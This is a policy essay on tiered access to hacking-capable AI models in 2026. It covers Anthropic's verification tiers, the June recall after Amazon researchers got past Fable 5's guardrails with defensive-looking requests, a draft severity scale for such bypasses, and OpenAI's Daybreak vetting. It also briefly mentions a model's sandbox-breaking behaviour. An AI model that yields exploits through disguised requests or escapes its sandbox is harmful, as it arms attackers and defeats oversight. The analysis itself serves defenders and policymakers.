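This partly avoids the problem of identical requests, because it limits the output instead of guessing the purpose of the request. Anthropic intends the product for code that customers own, but anyone can copy open-source code, and a list of its unpatched flaws is useful to an attacker. The attacker would still have to write the exploits or get them from another model.

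Anthropic followed with Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September and dropped most of its rule about hard-to-find flaws. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models explains that everyone can now use the public one to find vulnerabilities in source code, the version of a program that people write and read. Anthropic already allowed this with Opus 5. Except with open-source software, limiting the permission to source code favours defenders a little, because a company has the source code of its own products and outsiders often have only the finished program.

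Anthropic also widened the safety margin again because the new model was better at hacking, but the company reports fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch. Both can be true if the classifiers became more accurate, so that fewer harmless requests scored high enough to fall inside the wider margin. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), some users could expect roughly 60% fewer cyber interventions per session.

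In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.1 accepted claims of authorisation that it couldn't verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5 did. Fable 5.1 has the same weights, so its classifiers have to make up for this weakness. Anthropic has relaxed some of those classifiers in the restricted tier, so preventing misuse there depends more on admitting the right people.

The current versions, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, came out on 9 November and still share one underlying model. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that cyber blocks fell by about 60% compared with Fable 5.1 in early testing, and that Anthropic considers the guardrails as robust as before. The classifiers still block penetration testing and exploit writing.

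A user affected by both 60% cuts would now see about one block for every six before September. But fewer blocks don't by themselves show that the classifiers have become better at telling requests apart. Blocks also fall when a company permits more, as Anthropic did with source code, or when security professionals move their requests from the public model to vetted accounts.

When Fable 5.2 blocks a cyber request, Opus 4.8 still answers it, although Anthropic has since released Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. The newer Opus models are probably too good at hacking to be a safe substitute. In a test with 1,829 published vulnerabilities, Opus 5.5 without its guardrails rediscovered 81.3%. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists 78.3% for Mythos 5.1, and Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6%. Opus 5.5 now has its own classifiers and also falls back to Opus 4.8. Defenders without vetted access therefore still get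 Opus 4.8 for blocked work, while the best models keep improving.

### The Cyber Verification Program

At the June launch, Penn had no clear timeline for letting more people apply for Mythos 5. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program already loosened the guardrails for vetted users, but only on the weaker Opus and Sonnet models. On 6 October, Anthropic added the Mythos models and split the programme into three tiers. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that the public models "block most cyber work" and that defenders need the strongest tools too.

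The table shows the tiers as they stood in early December, according to the updated edition of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

| Tier | Main work it allows | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether a suspected flaw is real | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
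| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration tests, exploit development | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids, research into the most severe techniques | Organisations | 25 | None |

All three tiers include Mythos 5.2. In June, "Mythos" meant the version with the cyber guardrails lifted, which was available to about 200 organisations at most. Now the same underlying model comes with four levels of cyber guardrail, one for Fable and three for Mythos. An independent researcher can apply for the first Mythos level on a paid plan.

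In the earlier example, 1,000 people request the React2Shell exploit in the same words, and ten of them are attackers. Suppose vetting approves 900 of the 990 defenders and, by mistake, one attacker. Those 900 defenders can then get help without the other nine attackers getting it too. But 90 defenders still go without, and the approved attacker can now use the restricted tier for everything else it allows.

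Some tiers are harder to get into than others. An individual applying for Defense Access shows a government photo ID, may have to take a live selfie, and describes their security work. These checks make misusing the account riskier for the applicant, because Anthropic knows whose it is, but they are much weaker evidence of the applicant's intentions than of their identity.

Red Team Access has more requirements. Applicants must attest that they run background checks, control the devices their testers use and restrict outgoing network connections. An established testing firm also needs one public proof of its standing, such as a recognised accreditation or a recent credit for finding a published vulnerability. A smaller firm without such proof must have been registered for at least a year, employ at least two certified testers, and supply a recent contract, report or client reference. A company's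 in-house team must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance.

That last requirement addresses authorisation directly, but the applicant confirms it only once, for all future tests. Anthropic still can't tell from a request whether anyone approved that attack. It relies on keeping records of what users do, which it requires by default, and on its right to withdraw access.

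Anthropic reviews every new organisation for Specialized Access together with the US government. It considers whether a government could force the organisation to hand over its access, and it is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. A skilled and honest security firm could therefore be turned down because of the country it works in or the clients it has.

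Some uses remain off limits in every tier, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks and mass destruction of data. Vetted users may also be refused help with work their tier allows, because Anthropic is still adjusting the classifiers.

The programme fits organisations better than people who work alone. Someone like Lachlan Davidson, who reported React2Shell through a bug bounty, could apply for Defense Access as an individual and use Mythos 5.2 to check whether a suspected flaw was real. Exploit development requires Red Team Access, which is closed to individuals regardless of their record. Even the two-day target for Defense Access may be too slow for a flaw like React2Shell, so defenders need to apply before an emergency.

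## The June 2026 recall of Fable 5 and the scale for rating bypasses

Every model Anthropic tried could also produce the one exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model. Anthropic therefore concluded that the bypass had exposed no "unique Mythos-level cyber capabilities" and had only reached into the safety margin.

This is good evidence that the output in Amazon's report was harmless, but much weaker evidence about what the same technique could have done with a harder target. According to Moussouris, the researchers used open-source code with published vulnerabilities and new code with vulnerabilities they had planted. That is a sensible way to test whether guardrails work, because the testers know which vulnerabilities are there. But a test that Haiku 4.5 can pass can't measure how much better Fable 5 is. To measure that, someone would have to try the bypass on a flaw that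 only a Mythos-class model can find, and Anthropic's published comparison covers only the vulnerabilities in the report.

The government and Anthropic may both have been right, because the government was worried about what the technique might release, while Anthropic responded with what the technique had released so far.

They could also disagree about the exploit itself. Alex Stamos, a security executive, told Axios that the White House seemed alarmed by Fable 5's ability to write a "proof of concept", code that demonstrates a flaw is real (*Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model*, 2026). Moussouris saw the same output as a tool for defenders. It was probably useful to both attackers and defenders, since a defender checking whether a server is still vulnerable may run much the same code as an attacker.

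Most security experts who commented publicly sided with Anthropic. More than 100 signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. They wrote that Mythos-class models are "quite good" at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities but "not uniquely good", as quoted in CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. They added that other commercial and open models could reproduce the findings. Moussouris believed she was the only outside expert who had read Amazon's report, so most of the others were relying on their experience with the models.

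On 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5's public release, the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to tell which of its users were foreign nationals, so it switched both models off for everyone.

Researchers at Amazon had found a bypass for Fable 5's guardrails. Fable 5, the public model, has the same weights as the restricted one, so a bypass could in principle give anyone the restricted model's skills. The government believed this had happened, and Anthropic denied it. The two sides had no agreed way to measure how serious a bypass was, so Anthropic has since proposed a scale.

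### From Amazon's report to the shutdown

*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) traces the recall to a phone call between Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, and White House officials. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors and was among the first partners in Glasswing. Its researchers stress-tested Fable 5 after the model's release on 9 June, found the bypass and told Anthropic. On 11 June, Jassy mentioned the bypass to the officials during a call about an unrelated topic. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the government's response to Mythos because of the danger to the financial system. Jassy told Bessent the same day, and added that he was worried about the cyber skills of all the leading models, including other companies' models.

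The researchers had used requests that looked like ordinary defensive work to get Fable 5 to identify a number of vulnerabilities and, in one case, write an exploit. Fable 5 refused their first request, and they needed several manual steps to get these results.

The two sides describe the next day very differently. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), an administration official says the government spent hours early on Friday 12 June trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. An Anthropic source says in the same article that the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", with no further details. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, alleged that Anthropic's chief executive,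 Dario Amodei, had called the bypass minor and refused to fix it. FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026) reports that a source close to Anthropic denied the company had refused to fix anything.

At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that immediately required it to have a licence to let anyone abroad, or any foreign national anywhere, use either model. US export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as a "deemed export" to their home country, so the order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Both models were offline by about 10 p.m., while Anthropic's other models stayed available.

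Anthropic says the government explicitly approved the release of Fable 5. But according to FOX Business' sources, officials had also told the company that the launch would be the first test of a new executive order on AI.

### A return in two steps

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday, but by Tuesday the talks had reached an impasse. Lutnick first eased the restrictions on 26 June, when a second letter let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to its own foreign employees and to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees. Fable 5 stayed barred. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) notes that the approved organisations were American.

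On 27 June, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Fable 5 still needed approval from the Pentagon and the National Security Agency (NSA). Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day. In return, Anthropic had promised to look for security risks and report them, to disclose malicious use, and to work with the government on how it releases models. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that Commerce can bring the controls back if Anthropic breaks these promises or circumstances change. The two tiers were then roughly back to where they had been before the recall (Fortune, 2026).

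The order also covered Mythos 5, which is odd if the bypass was the whole problem. Anthropic had already lifted the cyber guardrails for the vetted partners who used that model, so they had little to gain from a bypass. These partners lost their best tool because of a flaw in a different tier's guardrails.

But the government also had doubts about the partners. Herrera and Nolan, citing The Washington Post, write that the administration approved a list of 111 organisations for Glasswing, then learned that Anthropic had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said the lab quickly cut off a telecoms company when the government asked. The NSA was reportedly pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

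Officials also worried about the government's own systems. One told the Associated Press that during a test, Mythos had found vulnerabilities in highly sensitive government systems within hours. The official stressed that this did not mean the model had exploited them in that time, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities in Classified US Government Systems, Official Says*. On the night of the order, an official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government hardened its national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks.

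The recall probably came from distrust of both the public tier's guardrails and the restricted tier's vetting. A better classifier could help only with the guardrails.

### What the bypass let out

Early reports disagreed about which model Amazon had bypassed. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 12 June, an administration official blamed a bypass of Mythos. The next day, Axios' sources said Amazon had reached "portions of" Mythos. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) then described Jassy as worried about both Mythos and Fable 5. FOX Business reported a workaround in Fable 5 that opened up the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) mentions only a bypass of Fable 5.

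These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* reports that the researchers had tested Fable 5, Mythos and an Opus model. Katie Moussouris, the bug bounty pioneer who wrote it, had privately received the researchers' report from Anthropic. Because Fable and Mythos share weights, "a bypass of Fable" and "access to Mythos" can also describe the same event, and the important question is how much of the models' shared capability the bypass unlocked.

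The government believed that the public tier gave users access to restricted capabilities. The NSA reviewed Amazon's findings and concluded that someone could remove the guardrails, according to eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington*. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks, as S&P Global (2026) reports. The government doesn't appear to have published that evaluation.

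Anthropic replied that weaker models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could also identify the vulnerabilities that Fable 5 had found. Every model that Anthropic tried could also produce the one exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, cheap model. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had exposed no "unique Mythos-level cyber capabilities" and had only reached into the safety margin.

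This is good evidence that the output in Amazon's report was harmless, but much weaker evidence about what the same technique could have done with a harder target. According to Moussouris, the researchers used open-source code with published vulnerabilities and new code with vulnerabilities they had planted. This is a sensible way to test whether guardrails work, because the testers know what there is to find. But an exploit that Haiku 4.5 can also write can't show how much better Fable 5 is. Testing that would require trying the bypass on a flaw that only a Mythos-class model can find, and Anthropic's published comparison covers only the vulnerabilities in the report.

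The government and Anthropic may both have been right, because the government was worried about what the technique might release, and Anthropic answered with what the technique had released so far.

People also disagreed about the exploit itself. In Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), Alex Stamos, chief product officer at the security company Corridor, said he thought the White House was alarmed by Fable 5's ability to write a "proof of concept", code that shows a flaw is real. Moussouris saw the same output as a tool for defenders. Like other dual-use work, it was probably both a threat and a defensive tool.

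More than 100 security experts sided with Anthropic and signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. They wrote that Mythos-class models are "quite good" at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities but "not uniquely good", as quoted in CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. Moussouris believed she was the only outside expert who had read Amazon's report, so the others were mostly relying on their experience with the models.

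Their argument would also undermine Anthropic's case for a restricted tier, since there is little reason to keep one if Mythos-class models aren't unusually good at hacking. Anthropic's position was narrower. It maintained that Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than any other model, and that this bypass hadn't given users access to that skill.

### The repair and its cost

Anthropic worked with the government to train an improved classifier, which blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. Anthropic wrote that in the remaining cases the model may give some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker.

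If one attempt in 100 got through and attempts were independent, someone who tried 100 times would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). In practice, similarly worded attempts tend to fail together, and a hundred blocked requests would stand out in Anthropic's records. More importantly, the figure covers only one specific technique. A different technique would have a different success rate, which nobody knows in advance.

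The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the Commerce Department that tests AI models, examined the safeguards from before and after the repair. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If so, experts in the department that ordered the recall thought highly even of the guardrails that Amazon got past, which is possible because guardrails can be very strong overall and still have a hole. The verdict comes from Anthropic's own announcement, and the company had a strong incentive to report the most flattering part.

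The new classifier hinders defenders because it flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic's announcement gave no figure for the increase. Moussouris had warned during the recall that any fix would make the model worse for defence, because the requests were defensive. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she argues that this happened, and that most of the organisations with the greatest need for AI's help will never qualify for Mythos.

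Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, one of the models that could find the same vulnerabilities in Anthropic's tests. Unless Opus 4.8's own guardrails stop the request, the user can still get roughly what Amazon's researchers got. If Anthropic's reading of the bypass is right, the repair took almost nothing away from attackers and made the model worse for people writing ordinary software. The repair makes more sense on the government's reading, that the danger was what someone might have found next with the technique.

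### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

A government deciding whether to recall a model needs to know how severe a bypass is, but in June there was no common way to rate severity. After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a draft scale that it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The first two of its four axes measure what a bypass gives an attacker, and the other two measure how quickly it could lead to real attacks.

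| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the bypass takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Existing tools already do as much | Expert-level output, or much faster work for experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | How many targets and kinds of attack it works for | A single vulnerability | Many different targets and attacks |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort it takes to turn the known technique into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
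| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get hold of the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted person keeps it secret | Already public |

Capability gain concerns skill at hacking, while ease of weaponisation concerns skill at using language models, so a bypass can score high on one and low on the other. For example, a prompt that anyone can paste in but that produces only beginner's material is easy to weaponise and gives little gain. Unreliable output also lowers the gain, because an attacker given a list of 50 suspected flaws may still need to be an expert to pick out the two real ones.

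The scorer adds the four scores and converts the total into one of five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below it.

A bypass with zero capability gain gets CJS-0, no matter how broad, easy or well known it is. For any other bypass, the calculated level is a minimum. People can raise it if they think the formula understates the danger, for example because nobody can fix the problem soon or because the bypass combines with another one.

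### Log4Shell at two dates

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a real vulnerability in Log4j, which is widely used software for recording what a program does. Log4Shell let attackers run virtually any code on an affected system. IBM's *What is Log4Shell?* gives its severity as 10, the maximum on the standard scale for software flaws, and estimates that 10% of digital assets were vulnerable.

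Anthropic gives the hypothetical example of someone bypassing a model's guardrails in December 2021 and getting it to find Log4Shell when no other tool or model could. The capability gain is large because the attacker gets a zero-day that works on a huge number of machines. But if the technique works only for this one vulnerability, it scores zero for breadth, which lowers the total. That total seems too low for one of the most dangerous flaws ever found. The floor rule is meant for such cases, and Anthropic lists a new, hard-to-find critical vulnerability in widely used software as a reason to raise the level, even if the technique is narrow or unreliable.

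Now suppose someone does the same thing with a present-day model. The model finds the same flaw, but every scanner already detects Log4Shell. The capability gain is zero, so scoring stops and the bypass gets CJS-0, even though the model behaved the same way in both cases.

The baseline can also change within days. Attackers could get a ready-made exploit for React2Shell two days after the patch. If a company had taken three days to score a bypass that produced such an exploit, it would have found no gain over what attackers could already get.

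Amazon's bypass would probably have rated CJS-0 on Anthropic's scale, if Anthropic is right that weaker models could do everything in the report. The government would have disagreed about the capability gain, so the scale would not have settled the dispute. But it does clarify what the two sides would need to test, which is how much the bypassed model adds to what an attacker could do with other available tools.

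### The trouble with a moving baseline

The scale measures bypasses against other available tools, following the same logic as Fable 5's launch rule on hard-to-find flaws. If it ignored those tools, a company might work to stop its model from explaining flaws that every scanner detects, and the extra blocks would hurt defenders most.

This way of measuring works less well when several companies have equally strong public models and a similar bypass works on all of them. With two such companies, neither bypass gives a capability gain over the other company's model, so each company could score its own as CJS-0. Neither then has much reason to fix its bypass, even though attackers would lose capability if both did.

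A bypass's rating depends on whether the baseline includes what other models do only after a bypass. Anthropic's draft scale compares a bypass with tools that attackers can already use, but doesn't specify whether those tools include bypassed models. On Amazon's report, Anthropic wrote that other public models could find the vulnerabilities without a bypass, which is the fairer comparison. It didn't say whether the same was true of the exploit. The question is harder for open-weight models, because nobody can restore guardrails on copies that people have already downloaded.

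Scores can also fall while the danger grows. In early June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models comparable to Mythos Preview within six to 12 months. If Anthropic was right, a bypass that would have been critical in June 2026 could score close to nothing by mid-2027, because attackers would have other ways to get the same help. The lower score would accurately reflect how little the bypass adds, but it wouldn't mean that attackers had become less capable.

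### Who does the scoring

Anthropic's draft doesn't specify who assigns the scores, and most of the obvious candidates have a stake in the result. A company whose model has a bypass would want a low score, particularly if a high one could lead to a recall, while its competitors might prefer a high one. Amazon, which found the June bypass and is helping to write the scale, has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic.

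The floor rule stops a company from lowering a score after calculating it, but doesn't stop the company from giving capability gain a low score at the start, and a zero there ends the process. The judgement about capability gain would have decided the June case. It requires expertise, because the scorer has to run the same task on many other models and decide whether their results are as good.

A public testing body such as CAISI or the UK AI Security Institute would be a more natural choice, since it tests models from several companies and doesn't sell any. The executive order gave US agencies until 1 August to set up a process for measuring what the leading models can do, but the process is classified, according to Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026). Secrecy makes sense for tests that could show attackers which models to use, but it could also prevent defenders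 who lose access in a recall from checking the reasons for it.

The US government may not be a neutral judge either. It had already fallen out with Anthropic over military use of Claude and labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat who wants Congress to set rules for testing and approving the strongest models, questioned whether objective national security concerns were driving the recall.

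### Nationality as a test of access

The order sorted users by nationality. It counted as foreign anyone who was neither a citizen nor a lawful resident of the United States, and any organisation incorporated elsewhere, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. A company can check nationality against a document, which it can't do with a claim in a prompt, but nationality is very weak evidence of whether someone is a defender.

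Of the 1,000 people in the example who request the React2Shell exploit in the same words, 990 are defenders and ten are attackers. Suppose 600 of the defenders and eight of the attackers are foreign. A nationality test would stop those eight attackers, but it would also stop the 600 defenders and let two American attackers through. The imaginary vetting process in the previous section admitted 900 defenders and one attacker. A nationality test could match that only if nearly all attackers were foreign and nearly all defenders were American.

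Anthropic already prohibited use from within China, so the order's main new effect was on people in other countries, including allies. Someone in China can hide their location, and a passport check would make that harder. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises AI companies and their customers to consider whether they need controls on users' nationality. Checking passports is practical for a few hundred partners, but much less so for a product with hundreds of millions of users.

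It isn't clear that the order was legal. A deemed export requires the "release" of a technology, and someone who uses Fable 5 over the internet sees its answers but not its weights or source code. A Harvard Law Review essay notes that Commerce has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. Commerce could reply that people can copy much of a model's skill by training another model on its answers, but the essay considers this a stretch too. A company challenged the order in court on 23 June, a week before Lutnick lifted it.

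### The charge of licensing in practice

On 2 June, ten days before the recall, President Trump signed an executive order setting up a voluntary framework for the most advanced models. Developers could give the government access up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" for early use. The order explicitly barred mandatory licensing, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026), but the Commerce Department later told Anthropic that it needed a licence.

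In an 18 June letter to Lutnick, members of Congress described this as a licence requirement on the "public distribution" of a model (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). A person familiar with the matter told Axios that it amounted to "a de-facto licensing regime", because no company would now risk crossing the White House. An administration official said any model at or above Mythos's level would have to go through the administration first.

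Axios reports that the government also reviewed a model from OpenAI, which said such reviews were not sustainable. Cooperation was still formally voluntary. When a congressman asked what would make the next company come forward voluntarily, Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal".

Even Anthropic thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases. It objects to how the June order was issued, and wants a process set out in law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Kessler confirmed that no other agencies reviewed the order, and said no such review was required.

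One advantage of the government's role in tiered access is that its intelligence agencies may know when an applicant has foreign ties that an AI company has no way to discover, as perhaps happened with the Korean telecoms firm. But Lutnick could change the list of 26 June whenever he liked, and a defender who wasn't on it had no published standard to meet. Anthropic said the letter of 12 June contained no specific details of the national security concern.

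## OpenAI's Daybreak and the vetting of users

OpenAI lets defenders apply for access, whereas Anthropic and the US government drew up the lists of who could use Mythos 5. OpenAI's programme began in February 2026 as Trusted Access for Cyber and is now part of Daybreak. In April, OpenAI was expanding it to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, while Project Glasswing had about 50 members.

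### From Trusted Access to Daybreak

OpenAI's models quickly got better at hacking in late 2025. *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 27% in August on capture-the-flag challenges, which are practice hacking puzzles, and that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November.

GPT-5.3-Codex followed on 5 February 2026. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it the company's first model to reach "high" for cybersecurity on the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's own scale of dangerous capabilities (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could automate whole attacks, but it added guardrails as a precaution and warned that they might hinder legitimate security work.

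OpenAI launched Trusted Access the same day to limit that damage. Its *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives "find vulnerabilities in my code" as an example of a request that could come from a defender or an attacker. Individuals could verify their identity online, and researchers who needed more permissive models could ask for an invitation. OpenAI also offered $10 million in free use to teams with a record of fixing flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure.

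OpenAI seems to have seen the programme as a stopgap at first. In *Cyber Safety*, it told users whose accounts the new guardrails had restricted that they could regain access to GPT-5.3-Codex by joining it. OpenAI wanted "very few users" to need to join, and planned in most cases to check individual requests instead of restricting whole accounts.

OpenAI expanded the programme instead. On 14 April, a week after Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, it announced more tiers and GPT-5.4-Cyber, its first model trained specifically to refuse security work less often. *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (OpenAI, 2026) reads like a reply to Glasswing, though it doesn't mention Anthropic. OpenAI wrote that it was neither practical nor appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and promised clear, objective criteria and increasingly automated checks. The programmer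 and blogger Willison (2026) found the announcement hard to follow, and pointed out that users still had to fill in an extra application form to get the best tools.

In May, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.5-Cyber and the Daybreak name. The AI Track's *OpenAI Launches Daybreak Cybersecurity Platform as a Rival to Mythos* describes Daybreak as a broader initiative with several levels of access. On 10 August, OpenAI sorted the vetted levels into two tiers. According to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders the general models with looser guardrails, for work such as code review, malware analysis and incident response. Daybreak Red adds the cyber models, for work such as exploit development and penetration testing.

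The newest cyber model is GPT-6 Cyber. Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*, counts it as OpenAI's fourth of the year.

| Model | Announced | Main change | First users |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Cyber | 14 April | Refuses less; can analyse finished programs without their source code | Vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 7 May | Refuses less than GPT-5.5, with little extra skill | Defenders of critical infrastructure |
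| GPT-5.6-Cyber | 10 August | Refuses far less; extra training in finding zero-days and chaining exploits | Approved users of Daybreak Red |
| GPT-6 Cyber | 5 November | Extra training to stay within the targets a researcher names | A small group of Red customers |

### One vulnerability at three levels of access

In OpenAI's React2Shell example from May, GPT-5.5 refused to write an exploit for public users but wrote one for a user with Trusted Access, and only GPT-5.5-Cyber would run it against a live server. OpenAI's warning to public users suggested rephrasing the request or joining Trusted Access. The first suggestion is slightly odd, because rephrasing the request doesn't make a working exploit less dangerous.

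Each higher access tier lets the user work closer to real systems. An exploit run against a test server on the user's own laptop harms nobody, whoever wrote it. When the target is a live system, the work is a penetration test if the owner has consented and a crime otherwise.

By August, OpenAI was using a harder example. It asked four versions of its models for a program that would get around a Mac's protections and read a browser's saved cookies. Cookies can keep people logged in, so a thief who copies them may get into an account without the password. A penetration tester may also copy them, to show a client what a thief could take. GPT-5.6-Cyber wrote the program. GPT-5.5-Cyber refused, and so did GPT-5.6 Sol, both with and without Blue access.

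### What an applicant has to show

Individuals can apply only for Blue. They must be at least 18, pay for an eligible plan and pass an identity check. In April, according to Willison, the check meant sending a photo of a government ID to the company Persona. They must also turn on Advanced Account Security, which requires two secure ways of signing in, and register at least one physical security key.

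Meeting these conditions doesn't guarantee approval. OpenAI also considers how risky the access would be, what the applicant wants to do with it, and their "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". That last criterion is far from objective, though OpenAI promised objective criteria in April. A well-known researcher can point to published vulnerabilities, but someone who looks after a school's computers would probably struggle to prove that ability.

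Rejected applicants may also never find out why. OpenAI's support staff can't override a verification decision or explain the checks behind it. Daybreak isn't available in every region, so some honest researchers can't use it.

Organisations apply through an administrator. OpenAI may ask about their security skills, the defensive work they want to do and the workspace they will use. One approval covers both the API and OpenAI's own apps, but Red needs separate approval. Buying more from OpenAI doesn't guarantee access. OpenAI's help pages are vaguer about vetting than Anthropic's rules for testing firms.

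### Checks after approval

OpenAI continues some checks after it approves a user. In August it announced that individuals would need a hardware security key from 1 September, and its help pages gave existing members until 1 October. The key is a small device with a secret that never leaves it, so a thief who tricks someone into revealing a password still can't sign in without the device. OpenAI verifies the key's model when the user registers it, and doesn't accept a passkey saved on a phone or in a password manager. Members who turn off Advanced Account Security, or who no longer have a qualifying key on the account, can lose access. To regain it, they have to fix the problem, verify their identity again and reapply.

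Approved users also don't get looser guardrails automatically. In Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, they have to turn on a switch that is off by default. Developers who use the API select the Daybreak level in each request, and on some models a request that leaves this out gets the standard guardrails. This makes accidents less likely, since an agent doing routine work keeps the standard guardrails unless somebody chooses to loosen them. It wouldn't stop a dishonest member, who can just turn the switch on.

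An organisation's owner chooses which employees and projects get access. OpenAI excludes the default API project, so the organisation has to create or choose a separate one for security work. OpenAI also tells organisations to keep Daybreak separate from anything that serves customers.

Members may not resell their access, build it into a product or pass requests through for other people. Without this rule, one approved company could give access to thousands of people OpenAI hasn't vetted. But OpenAI makes exceptions for partners. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* reports that Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks can use the models in security products, managed services and work with customers. OpenAI depends on those companies to know who their customers are, much as Anthropic depended on a supplier when outsiders got into Mythos Preview.

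The conditions for GPT-6 Cyber are stricter still. An organisation in Red needs a separate approval for the model, and by default its API requests must come from approved networks. Projects that use Zero Data Retention, a privacy setting, must also meet a condition OpenAI calls Private Safety Processing. In April, OpenAI had warned that such settings could limit access to its permissive models because they let it see less of what users do. Customers who reach its models through another company's platform pose a similar problem.

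### What the completion rates measure

When OpenAI launched Blue and Red, it published the results of an internal test called the Advanced Cybersecurity Completion Rate. The test measures how often a model complies with requests for advanced work, such as chaining exploits, bypassing a login or giving an ordinary account administrator privileges.

| Model and access | Requests completed | Difference from the public tier |
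|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public | 1.5% | None |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with Blue | 2.0% | Classifiers lifted |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber with Red | 57.3% | An earlier model, trained to refuse less |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber with Red | 95.0% | The same base model, trained to refuse much less |

Lifting the classifiers barely changed the result. OpenAI's announcement doesn't give the number of requests in the test, but if there were 200, the gap between 1.5% and 2.0% would be a single request. Retraining the model raised the rate by 93 percentage points, so nearly all of the refusals Blue users met came from the model's own training.

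The classifiers may be able to stop more requests than the published figures show. Suppose the test had 1,000 requests. GPT-5.6 Sol would have answered 15 with the classifiers on and 20 with them off, so the classifiers stopped about five requests that the model would have answered. The model refused the other 980 by itself. The published figures would be the same whether the classifiers could have caught all 980 or none of them. To find out, OpenAI could run GPT-5.6-Cyber behind the public classifiers and count how many requests still got through. That number would matter a lot if a bypass defeated the model's trained refusals, because the classifiers would then be the main remaining safeguard.

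The figures do show that loosening the classifiers does little for advanced work. Blue access gives almost no extra help with these requests, whether to a penetration tester or to an attacker who has talked their way in. Blue is therefore fairly safe to open to many people, but poorly suited to those who write exploits for a living.

Blue helps with easier requests. GPT-5.5 wrote the React2Shell exploit for a user with Trusted Access in May, and OpenAI recommends Blue as a starting point for most defenders. But the August announcement includes no comparable completion rates for malware analysis or code review, so it is hard to tell how much most defenders gain.

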